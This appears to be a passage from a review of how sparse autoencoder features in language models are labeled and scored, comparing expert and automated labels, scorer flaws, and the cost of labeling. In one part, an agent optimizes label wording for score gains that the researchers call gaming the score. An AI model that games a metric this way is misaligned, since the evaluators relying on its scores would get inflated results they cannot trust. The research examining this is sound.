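The agent's tools did not raise its scores above Delphi's, though Parkhamchuk and Payne found its labels shorter and more readable. Agents can apparently do better. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* reports that a system that tests competing hypotheses against several measures improved on one-shot labels for models in the same Gemma 2 family.

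The experts' result is surprising. Either they wrote worse labels than a small language model did, or their labels were fine and the scorer handled them badly.

### Worse labels or a poor scorer

One feature allows a fairly clean test. Delphi's label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The expert's label, which covered "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far" and "to" in "to date", scored 59%.

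Applied correctly, the expert's label picks out every text that contains "so far", as Delphi's does, and adds only texts that contain "thus far" or "to date". If the feature is active on those too, the expert's label should score at least as well as Delphi's. If it isn't, the expert's label should lose points only on inactive texts that contain one of the extra phrases. Such texts would have to make up more than a third of the test set to explain a 38.5-point loss, which is not plausible when inactive texts are drawn at random. So whether or not the expert was right about "thus far", most of the loss must come from the scorer, which failed to apply a label that a person would find easy.

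For the feature that anticipates application-related words, the expert's label scored 55% and Delphi's description of the inputs scored 85.5%. The scorer may have made no mistake here, because detection is a poor test of labels for output features. The 55% is therefore little evidence against the expert's label and no evidence for it. An intervention score would have been a better test. Delphi's 85.5% does show that the feature has a regular input pattern, which the expert's label left out.

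A third example is harder to interpret. An expert described one feature as active on grammatical words used in nonstandard ways. The label held up in manual testing but scored only 30.5% on detection and 26.5% on fuzzing. If active and inactive texts are equally common, a useless label should score about 50%. Scores this far below chance mean that the scorer's answers mostly contradicted the feature's actual activity. Either the scorer misunderstood "nonstandard", or the manual tests missed something.

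Parkhamchuk and Payne favor the view that the scorer penalizes careful labels. They found that a feature's strongest activations often look clean, while the weaker ones, which make up more than 98% of the total, look different and much noisier. An expert who tries to cover the weaker activations has to add qualifications, which make the label harder for the scorer to apply as a rule.

Noise cannot fully explain the gap, however. The researchers also sorted the features by how much of their total activation falls on a single token. For the five most concentrated features, where one token accounts for at least half, the experts' labels averaged 70.0% across the three scores, compared with 91.6% for the agent's and 89.5% for Delphi's. These should be the easiest features to describe, yet the experts' labels still trailed by about 20 points. This suggests a problem with how the experts phrased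 their labels, or with what they chose to describe, more than a problem with messy features.

The embedding scores, which depend only on similarity, also suggest that the experts' labels identified the right subject, since they scored within two points of the other methods. But all three sources scored almost the same, so the measure may be too coarse to separate good labels from mediocre ones.

The agent's behavior is further evidence against the scorer. In one run, it tested four theories about a feature, then tried 45 rewordings for a two-point gain without investigating further. It seldom used steering, because labels about outputs do not raise detection or fuzzing scores. As the researchers improved its instructions, its labels came to resemble Delphi's. A simple script that tried several labeling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent. The researchers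 regard this as gaming the score.

Volunteers who labeled features on Neuronpedia had raised similar problems. One complained about "GPT's incorrect answer, which scores more points", and another thought the top-scoring label was accurate only because it overgeneralized. These are anecdotes from people whose labels had lost, but they describe the same weakness that the broad "stop" label has.

The evidence suggests that a poor scorer is the main reason for the gap, but it doesn't establish that the experts' labels were better. Parkhamchuk and Payne call them better by their five criteria, but the experts wrote to those criteria, while the automated systems were optimizing for the score. Settling this would require giving people both sets of labels and seeing which set lets them predict the features more accurately.

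The comparison is also limited because all 27 features come from one layer of one small model. Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the automated labels and scored them, so it may have found its own style of label easier to use. A stronger scorer might also handle qualifications better, since EleutherAI found that a label's score changes with the size of the scorer.

Parkhamchuk and Payne also suggest that scores have a ceiling because many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, and they call their results weak evidence for this. The best scores fell from 91.6% for the most concentrated features to 76.7% for the most diffuse, as they would if there were a ceiling. The experts' low scores are not evidence for one, however, because if a ceiling were limiting everyone, the experts should have scored close to it too.

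### How well automated scores match human judgment

Recognizing what a feature responds to is a separate skill from describing it. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, compared people and models on the first skill without using any labels. In their task, called intruder detection, a person or model sees five short texts and has to pick the one that doesn't activate the feature, the intruder. The active tokens are marked in the other four, and random tokens are marked in the intruder so that it doesn't stand out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time.

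The two researchers did the task themselves on 105 features from a small language model, SmolLM2 135M. They found the intruder 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations. A third of the features scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same task, and its scores ranked the features much as the human scores did, with a rank correlation of 0.83. People generally did better than the model. Part of their advantage may have come from seeing the same feature several times, while the model started afresh with each set of texts, and newer models might do better. Still, the people's results make it unlikely that the experts on Neuronpedia scored badly because people are poor at seeing these patterns.

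Paulo and Belrose also compared their own scores with several automated measures on the same features:

| Automated measure | Correlation with human intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Similarity among activating texts, from a small embedding model | 0.78 |
| Fuzzing | 0.77 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.75 |
| Detection | 0.48 |

Detection, the most common score, is the weakest here. Squaring the correlations gives the share of the variation in human scores that each measure accounts for, which is about 59% for fuzzing and only 23% for detection. Someone who wants to know which features a person would find coherent should use fuzzing, or the embedding measure, which needs far less computing power. (The embedding model needed special training for the task, and its correlation without that training was only 0.42.)

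The correlations compare different features, so they don't show that fuzzing also picks the better of two labels for the same feature. Fuzzing scores can be high for coherent features and low for incoherent ones, yet still rank a crude label above a careful one for the same feature. The experts' labels scored almost as badly on fuzzing as on detection, so switching to fuzzing would not have made them score well.

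### Agreement between people

Human judgment is only useful as a standard if people agree with one another. Paulo and Belrose compared two human raters on 40 features and found that their scores correlated at 0.87. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. Each person saw only three to five sets of texts per feature, so each score could take at most six values. The raters had designed the task or worked on the project, and outsiders might agree less.

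Agreement in intruder detection is agreement about which features have a visible pattern. Two people can both spot the intruder every time and still describe the pattern differently, one as "units of measurement" and the other as "quantities in technical text". Intruder detection doesn't test a label's wording or level of generality, which also matter.

Larger pools of raters bring other problems. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), a study of labels for neurons in image models, notes that most human evaluations check only whether a label matches the inputs with the highest activations. These evaluations would miss most of the noisy activations that the experts on Neuronpedia were trying to cover. In the supplement to the published version, Oikarinen (2026) adds that crowd workers often make mistakes and may favor simple descriptions over more complex concepts that require specialist knowledge.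 If so, replacing a language model with crowd workers could reproduce the bias against qualified labels. Oikarinen suggests recruiting experts for labels in specialized fields.

### Medical experts as scorers

Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, did use experts. Both researchers work at Doctolib, a French health technology company, and study search systems for medical texts. These systems turn each question and each passage into one vector and look for passages whose vectors are close to the question's. The researchers trained SAEs on these vectors, so each feature describes a whole passage instead of a single token. A small medical language model then wrote labels such as "kidney stones" or "infant health", each with a short description.

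Five medical experts read the labels and rated, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 4 ("definitely yes"), whether each feature would be active on a given passage. There were 30 features and 30 passages, and half of the passages were active. The average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with actual activity. A randomly chosen active passage had a 92% chance of a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. The combined ratings were right for 27 of the 30 passages, and all three errors were active passages that the experts had judged inactive.

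People can evidently use automated labels when the labels are good. But the researchers drew the 30 features at random from the 60 with the highest automated scores, so the result doesn't show how well people can use labels for ordinary features. In the dictionary they analyzed most closely, 2,379 features qualified for scoring, and 60 would be about the top 2.5%. A language model using the same kind of label across all the scored features reached a correlation of only 0.44. The difference between 0.44 and 0.81 reflects both the choice of features and the choice of scorer, and averaging five people's ratings also removes some individual errors.

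The test used about one passage per label, so it couldn't show much about a label's boundaries either. An expert given the label "kidney stones" and a passage about acne will correctly answer no, even if the feature is only about one treatment for kidney stones.

As a baseline for the written labels, researchers in the same study also gave the scorer a plain list of the words most distinctive of each feature's top texts. Producing the list required no language model, and the scorer did equally well with it (a correlation of 0.439, against 0.440 for the written labels). When the scorer was given example passages and questions instead, the correlation fell to 0.308. So for features that correspond to medical topics, a label is more useful than raw examples, but the labeler's sophistication hardly matters. It probably matters more for features that depend on grammar or affect the next word.

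### Which tasks these comparisons measure

Most of these studies are about naming. OpenAI, EleutherAI, and Parkhamchuk and Payne all compared names written by people with names written by models, and all used a language model to score them. People's names scored higher in 2023, and automated systems' names scored higher in 2026. Some of this change comes from better explainers and better units to label, but the "so far" example shows that some of it comes from the scorer.

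The evidence on checking is more favorable to people. They predicted activations better than the scorer did in OpenAI's project and were somewhat better at finding intruders in Paulo and Belrose's. The medical experts also did well with model-written labels. Checking may therefore be a better use of scarce human time than naming, at least for features where automated scores disagree or a label has to cover effects on output.

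None of the comparisons had people or models judge which features matter. Parkhamchuk and Payne took the first 50 features in a dictionary, and Bouchacourt and Brison took high-scoring features. This also makes the 38% fault rate a limited guide for anyone who plans to examine only important features. A ranking by effect on the model's output would probably include more output features than the first 50 did, and automated labels describe output features worst.

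## When a well-scored label misleads

Parkhamchuk and Payne found faults in 38% of the automated labels they examined, most of which a person could see by studying the feature. But a label can look right, score well and still lead people to a wrong conclusion. A high detection score shows only that the label helps a scorer separate the feature's activating texts from random texts. People who rely on labels usually assume more, for instance that the feature affects what the model does, or that it activates whenever its subject comes up.

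### Labels that don't predict effects

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8.

They first took each label literally. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each one. On average, a neuron activated on 64% of these examples, and only half of the examples that activated it fitted its label. The neuron labeled "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it activated in a sentence about Philadelphia.

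These labels could score well for the same reason as the broad "stop" label: random texts seldom expose the error, and GPT-4's test used only five per neuron. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "2000 and 2001". Half of what the label picks out is wrong, yet the score suffers only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $q$ of all texts contain it, the chance of this is

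$$1-(1-q)^5 \approx 5q$$

or about 0.5% if one text in a thousand contains "2001".

The second test checked whether neurons cause the behavior their labels describe. For example, while the model reads "The year after 2023 is", the researchers replace a neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the output should change from 2024 to 2001. The researchers swapped activations in groups of neurons this way, using tasks such as converting units, changing verb tenses and naming capitals. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant words had much more effect. So the labels lost useful information that the activations contained about which neurons mattered.

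These 2023 labels describe neurons, which are poor units. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior. SAE features are better units, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues used an output test and found a similar gap between what activates a feature and how it affects the model's output. Finding this error takes an intervention, such as steering or ablation, because comparing a label with activating texts can't reveal it.

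Ablation scores can also mislead. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed each one. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The cause was a few extremely large activations, which put most of the variation along a single direction. Each SAE rebuilt this direction from a different set of features, and removing one of them upset the balance among the rest. When the researchers removed the direction before training, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features had a match, depending on the model. Without such a correction, a large ablation effect may reflect how one SAE divided up the activations and reveal little about the labeled concept.

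### Features that miss similar texts

Detection tests rarely include a text that fits the label but does not activate the feature. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for such texts. They define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples.

The sensitivity estimates did not use labels. For each feature, GPT-4.1-mini read 15 short texts that activated it and wrote ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity was the share of new texts that activated it. Had the new texts been written from a label, the feature might have failed to activate on them only because the label was wrong. In early trials, adding automated labels to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

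The researchers measured 2,061 features from a million-feature dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, and most did well. But of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) activated on at most half of the new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth.

The problem could have been in the new texts, so the researchers had people check them. Annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a high-scoring feature with that feature's activating examples. The set also included real activating texts and texts written for other features, and the annotators did not know which was which. They rated 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the feature's activating examples, close to the 83% for real activating texts, and called only one of the 62 unrelated. So most of the failed texts should have activated their features.

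The 6% comes from a favorable sample. Tian and colleagues had dropped 79% of the features they drew because these were too rare or did not activate reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get larger, so the problem may grow as researchers extract more features.

One known cause is feature absorption. The sparsity penalty discourages activating two features where one will do, so once a dictionary has a feature for algebra, its feature for mathematics may stop activating on algebra. The label "mathematics" would still fit every text that activates the broader feature, but anyone using that feature to find mathematical texts would miss the algebra. The same gap in a feature labeled "harmful requests" would be more serious, because some harmful requests would go unnoticed.

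### Other languages, scripts and wordings

In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested missed text that has the same meaning in another form. Serbian is useful for this because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one to the other. A difference between the two versions of a sentence therefore can't come from its meaning, grammar or word choice.

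The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases. Karne selected features of Gemma 3 27B that activated on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels on Neuronpedia described a subject, not a language or a spelling. The label implies that the feature should activate on every other version of the sentence as well. The miss rate is the share of feature-sentence pairs for which it does not:

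| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the average miss rate for Serbian was 30.1%, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. The features also missed Serbian in Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as in Latin script. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" activated on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Miss rates were higher for the forms that are probably rarer in training text. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7%, and Serbian for less than 0.3%.

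The measured gap between languages is an upper bound, because every selected feature had already activated on the English original and a Russian paraphrase, which made it especially likely to activate on rewordings in those two languages. The comparison between the Serbian scripts does not have this bias. Karne recorded only the features active at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. A more general feature may also have taken the place of a missing one.

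Different labels would probably not have helped much, since labels from two explainers gave almost the same ratio between the scripts (1.35 and 1.36). Karne suggests showing the explainer examples in several languages, or flagging features that respond differently to equivalent texts, but has not tested either idea. A person who reads an English label beside English examples cannot notice the problem. Running translations through the model would expose it, if the translations are good. Native speakers accepted without changes 96% of the English paraphrases that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote for this study, but only 71% of the Serbian ones.

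### One label for many features

A label can be true of a feature but fail to identify it because the label fits many other features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) calls this descriptive collision, which is the reverse of polysemanticity.

McCann reanalyzed 722 hand-labeled features from an earlier study of circuits. The features came from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, a small open model. The study's researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", covered 101 features in 18 places in the two models.

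To measure the overall loss, McCann uses the mutual information between features and labels, which is how much learning the label narrows down which feature it belongs to. If there are $N$ features and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, it is

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to pick out one feature, and the sum is the uncertainty that remains once the label is known. Take four features, two labeled "plural nouns", one labeled "she" and one labeled "he". Picking out one of four takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. The labels "she" and "he" leave no uncertainty. "Plural nouns" leaves a choice between two features, which is 1 bit, and applies half the time:

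$$I = 2 - \left(\tfrac{2}{4}\log_2 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 1 + \tfrac{1}{4}\log_2 1\right) = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

$I$ would be 2 bits if the four labels were all different and 0 if they were all the same. For the 722 features, the labels supplied 6.65 of the 9.50 bits needed to identify a feature. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a choice among about seven features ($2^{2.85} \approx 7.2$).

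These figures probably overstate the problem for an ordinary sample of features. Thirteen of the 15 most common labels are about singular or plural nouns, subjects or verbs, which suggests that many of the features came from work on one narrow grammatical task and so would tend to have similar labels. Some of the overlap may also be real redundancy, with the model representing the same thing in several layers. The exact numbers are also uncertain, because McCann reports 470 features from one model and 277 from the other, with one duplicate, and these don't add up to 722.

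The figures understate the problem in another respect, because only identical labels count as a collision. For example, "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels.

People wrote all of these labels. McCann did not measure how often automated labels collide, but expects them to do so at least as often, because explainers also write short, general phrases and detection scores do not penalize this. Automated labels might instead collide less often in this strict sense, because longer labels are rarely identical word for word.

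Detection can't reveal a collision because it tests one feature at a time. McCann's remedy, discrimination scoring, compares a feature $f$ with the $k$ features whose activity overlaps with it most. For each such neighbor $g$, the scorer receives the label of $f$ and two texts. One text, $t^+$, activates $f$ but not $g$, and the other, $t^-$, activates $g$ but not $f$. If $J(t)$ is the scorer's estimate of the probability that $f$ is active on text $t$, the score is

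$$S_{\mathrm{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g} \Pr\big[J(t^+) > J(t^-)\big]$$

Suppose one of the "plural nouns" features in the example is active on plural nouns in algebra and the other on plural nouns in recipes. A scorer given the label "plural nouns" would have no reason to prefer a sentence about polynomials to one about onions, so the score would be about 0.5. "Plural nouns in algebra" would score close to 1. Renaming the features "plural nouns A" and "plural nouns B" would raise the mutual information to 2 bits but leave the discrimination score at 0.5, so discrimination is the better test of a label.

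McCann has not run discrimination scoring, but estimates that with eight neighbors and four pairs of texts for each, it would cost about 32 times as much as detection. A simpler proposal is to divide each detection score by the number of features that share the label. This needs no new model calls, but it would cut a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" to 0.009 even if the label were accurate. Any explainer could also avoid the penalty by adding a meaningless word to the label.

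A person can spot features that share a label by sorting the list of labels, but not by reading one label at a time. The details that distinguish these features may already be available. Some of the 101 "plural nouns" features came with notes, such as "algebra contexts" or "scientific and coding contexts", that the short label left out.

### Labels for features of random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the common assumption that a well-labeled feature is evidence of something the model has learned. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random noise in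 place of each token, and scores fell to near chance.

A likely reason is that even a random network receives the same input vector each time a given word appears, so an SAE can still find features for single words. The label for such a feature can be perfectly accurate. Heap and colleagues looked for a difference that the scores had missed by measuring how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of its total activation that falls on token $v$, the entropy is

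$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Entropy is 0 for a feature that is active on only one token and 3 bits for one spread evenly over eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models, as expected if features there respond to more abstract subjects, but tended to stay lower in the random models.

The scores of trained and random models don't always overlap. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work in which label scores distinguished trained one-layer models from random ones, and their own random models scored relatively poorly when they were small. They claim only that a high average label score does not prove that an SAE has found something the model learned, not that SAEs find nothing learned in trained models.

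Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but limited what the SAE could learn. In their closest baseline, each decoder direction had to stay near its random starting point. This baseline's features scored 0.87 on a detection test, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and did about as well on a test of editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72). Some of the baseline's features had labels like "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

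This baseline is only partly random. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, which allowed it to turn by about 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to the starting direction, whereas two random directions in a space this large would have a similarity close to 0. The encoder, which determines when a feature is active and therefore what its label should describe, was also free to learn. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. Label scores can therefore reveal a random encoder, but they barely distinguish an ordinary SAE from one whose directions could turn only a limited amount. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

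One possible remedy is to train a second SAE and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports high detection scores for features of a randomly initialized GPT-2, even though these features did not recur across training runs. But requiring recurrence would also exclude many features of trained models, since only 44% to 68% of features recurred in the trained models that Delisle and Tan studied. Other automatic measures may not show which labels to trust either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that, for SAEs trained on image models, the standard measures of interpretability correlated neither with one another nor with label scores.

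### Tests that give away the answer

The test texts can also inflate a score. Xupeng Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests that Neuronpedia had stored for 500 random features of GPT-2. Each text was 17 tokens long, and in 91% of the activating texts the strongest activation fell on the middle token. Correct marks therefore nearly always included the middle token, while wrong marks nearly always missed it. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels.

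Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen rebuilt them from the code. If the wrong marks were really in random positions, the rule would score 0.880 and no longer clearly beat the language models. But a rule that uses only the number of marks does not depend on their positions, and it scored 0.969.

Delphi has a similar flaw. It marks the same position in every wrong example, and a rule based on that position scored 0.978. Delphi also reuses a random seed, so the explainer has already seen 10 of each feature's 50 test texts. In OpenAI's simulation data, the five texts that most activate a neuron come first in the file. A rule that predicted activity on only those five had a correlation of 0.227 across 400 neurons, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4, which had the labels but did not see the order.

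The language models showed little sign of using these shortcuts. Chen found 16 test items per scorer in which the middle mark pointed to the wrong answer, and the scorers rarely followed it. Parkhamchuk and Payne's results also suggest that their scorer read the labels. If their version of Delphi had this flaw, a scorer that exploited it would have given almost every label a high fuzzing score, but the experts' labels averaged only 59%.

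Scorers trained for the task are a greater concern. Chen trained a small model to predict activations from these stored texts, and a version that was given no labels still reached 83% of the full version's score. A token's position in a text is the kind of hidden cue that Choi and colleagues worried about.

The flaw may affect the size of scores more than the ranking of features. Chen used a commercial scoring model to compare simulation scores for 49 features on the stored texts and on ordinary text cut at random points. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored texts to 0.331 on the ordinary text, but the features ranked similarly on both (correlation 0.732). The flaw may not explain the whole drop, because the two sets of texts also differed in length and in their share of activating texts.

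Cutting texts at random points removes the clue from the middle token, and choosing wrong marks the same way as correct ones should remove the other clues, though Chen has not built such a test. A simpler check is to shuffle the labels among the features and score them again. Shuffled labels scored 0.013 on the ordinary text, so the scorer must have been using the labels there.

### What a reader could notice

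Of these six problems, only collision is visible from the labels themselves, and only to someone who reads many of them together. For the others, a person who also examines the evidence might find a warning sign at best:

| Problem | What a person could notice | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature lacks the effect its label suggests | Nothing in the activating texts | Steering or ablation |
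| The feature misses similar texts | Nothing, since activating examples leave these texts out | New texts modeled on the examples |
| The feature misses other languages or scripts | All the examples are in one language | Translations and transliterations |
| Many features share the label | Repeated labels in a sorted list | Discrimination scoring |
| The feature reflects the text or the method, not what the model learned | The feature is active on only one word | The same procedure on a random network, or a second SAE |
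| The test gives away the answer | A pattern in the test texts or marks | Shuffled labels, or a rule that ignores labels |

Software can run nearly all of these experiments, but two of them need people to check the materials. Without annotators, a missed text in the sensitivity study could have been caused by the model that wrote it, and some of the misses in Serbian could have come from bad paraphrases if native speakers hadn't checked them.

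## How many labels are needed and what they cost

The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet has 33,554,432 features. About 65% of them were dead on a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves about 12 million to label, all from one layer of one model.

Even this count depends on the sample. If a feature is active on a share $q$ of all tokens, and its activations are independent of one another, the chance that it never activates in ten million tokens is

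$$(1-q)^{10{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-10{,}000{,}000\,q}$$

A feature active on one token in ten million has a 37% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million tokens, and a feature active on one token in a hundred million has a 90% chance. Some of the 22 million "dead" features are therefore probably just rare. Rare features are also harder to label because the model must process more text to find examples. Delphi uses 40 activating texts to write a label and 100 more to score it. For a feature active on one token in ten million, finding those 140 texts requires running the model on about 1.4 billion tokens.

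### Human labor for one layer

With a working year of 1,800 hours, labeling the 12 million live features by hand would take:

| Time per label | Hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 200,000 | 111 |
| 5 minutes | 1 million | 556 |
| 30 minutes | 6 million | 3,333 |

The times per label are assumptions. One minute is enough to glance at a few activating texts and type a phrase. Five minutes leaves time to look at weaker activations, and thirty minutes leaves time to write test prompts and steer the model.

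Some uses don't require every label. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, so a person who wants to understand a single token needs at most a few hundred labels, which would take about 25 hours at five minutes each. A complete set is mainly useful for searching the whole dictionary, including for things nobody thought to test with a prompt.

### What automated labels cost

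EleutherAI published token counts and prices for its pipeline in July 2024. Writing a label took about 963 input tokens and 30 output tokens, so a million labels cost $160 with GPT-4o mini or $3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, labeling 12 million features would cost about $1,900 or $41,000.

Scoring labels costs far more than writing them. EleutherAI's prices for scoring a million features, $125 with the cheaper model and $2,540 with the more expensive one, cover only five texts per feature. Its tests used 70 texts per feature for detection and 70 for fuzzing, or 28 calls of five texts each. At that rate, scoring 12 million labels would cost about $42,000 or $853,000, depending on the model. EleutherAI also estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Claude 3.5 Sonnet would cost $8,500. One label and one scoring call per feature would cost about the same ($8,910),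 so the estimate probably leaves out most of the scoring.

Prices change quickly, but the token counts make it easy to redo the calculation. If a model costs $p_{\mathrm{in}}$ dollars per million input tokens and $p_{\mathrm{out}}$ dollars per million output tokens, the cost in dollars per million features is

$$C_{\mathrm{label}} = 963\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + 30\,p_{\mathrm{out}}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{score}} = 28\,(778\,p_{\mathrm{in}} + 12\,p_{\mathrm{out}})$$

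At $1 for input and $5 for output, for example, 12 million labels would cost about $13,000 to write and $282,000 to score. Delphi's later prompts contain more example text, which would raise the writing cost by up to about three-quarters.

With an open model, the main expense is computing time. On a single graphics card, a compressed version of Llama 3 70B took 3.1 seconds to write a label and 4.3 seconds for each scoring call. At that speed, one card would take about 14 months to write 12 million labels and 46 years to score them, though a hundred cards could do the scoring in under six months.

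Agents cost much more than one-step labeling. The agent that Parkhamchuk and Payne built cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, and its long runs used 60,000 to 350,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a one-step label. The table compares these methods with human labor at an assumed $50 an hour and uses EleutherAI's 2024 prices for one-step labels.

| Method | Cost for 12 million features |
|---|---|
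| One-step labels, not scored | $1,900 to $41,000 |
| One-step labels, each scored on 140 texts | $44,000 to $894,000 |
| Agent | $4.7 million to $20.4 million |
| People, 1 minute per label | $10 million |
| People, 5 minutes per label | $50 million |
| People, 30 minutes per label | $300 million |

At this wage, running the agent on one feature costs as much as 28 seconds to two minutes of a person's time. That is cheaper than a careful human label but not necessarily than a hasty one. Since the agent's labels scored no better than Delphi's, running it on every feature would be hard to justify.

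### How many labels people must check

People can estimate the error rate of 12 million labels without reading most of them, because the precision of the estimate depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the dictionary. If people check $n$ randomly chosen labels and find that a share $p$ are faulty, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

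For the 19 faults in 50 labels that Parkhamchuk and Payne found, $p$ is 0.38 and the margin is about 13 percentage points. If the true rate is near 38%, a more precise estimate would take:

| Margin of error | Labels to check | Hours at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 13 points | 50 | 4 |
| 5 points | 360 | 30 |
| 3 points | 1,010 | 84 |
| 1 point | 9,050 | 754 |

One person could therefore estimate the share of faulty labels to within three percentage points in a little over two weeks. But a rate of 38% would mean about 4.6 million faulty labels, and the check would identify only the few hundred in the sample.

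A low average error rate also doesn't show that the labels for rare, important features are accurate. Suppose that 1,200 of the 12 million features matter for safety. If all 1,200 of their labels were wrong and every other label were right, the overall error rate would be 0.01%. A random sample of 1,010 labels would have about a 90% chance of containing none of the 1,200.

People would have to sample the important features separately. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels in a group are wrong, they would need to check about 300 and find no errors, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. At five minutes per label, this would take only about 25 hours. Finding the group is harder, because people need a way to choose features that doesn't depend on the labels. If they search the labels for safety features, they will miss the features whose labels don't mention the danger, and the labels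 they do check will look more reliable than the full set is.

### More layers and larger dictionaries

Two newer public collections cover every layer of their models, mostly with smaller dictionaries. For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team trained SAEs on every layer of seven models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, did so for five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with separate SAEs at three points in each layer. The table takes one dictionary for each point covered:

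| Dictionaries | Layers | Features | Person-years at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, live features only | 1 | 12 million | 556 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5.2 million | 243 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, wider version | 48 | 6.3 million | 291 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 262,144 features at each point | 62 | 48.8 million | 2,257 |

*Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number of dead features in almost all of its SAEs, so nearly all of those features would need labels. The Gemma figure includes any dead features, so it is an upper bound. Both collections include alternative dictionaries for the same layers, with different sizes or numbers of active features. *Qwen-Scope* has about 37 million features when all of these dictionaries are counted.

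A 64-layer model with 12 million live features at every layer would have 768 million in total, and labeling them at one minute each would take about 7,100 person-years. Some of those labels would be repeats. When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from several layers, they found that features from different layers often represented roughly the same concept, and they changed their method to skip the near-duplicates. One label might then serve several layers, but McDougall and colleagues list matching features between layers as an open problem.

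Larger dictionaries add labeling work partly through feature splitting. For example, eleven features in the largest dictionary replaced Claude 3 Sonnet's single San Francisco feature. The old label would be true of most or all of them but wouldn't tell them apart, so someone has to write eleven narrower labels to get any benefit from the larger dictionary. Larger dictionaries also contain features for new concepts. Templeton and colleagues found a group of earthquake features in the two larger dictionaries with no counterpart among the nearby features in the smallest.

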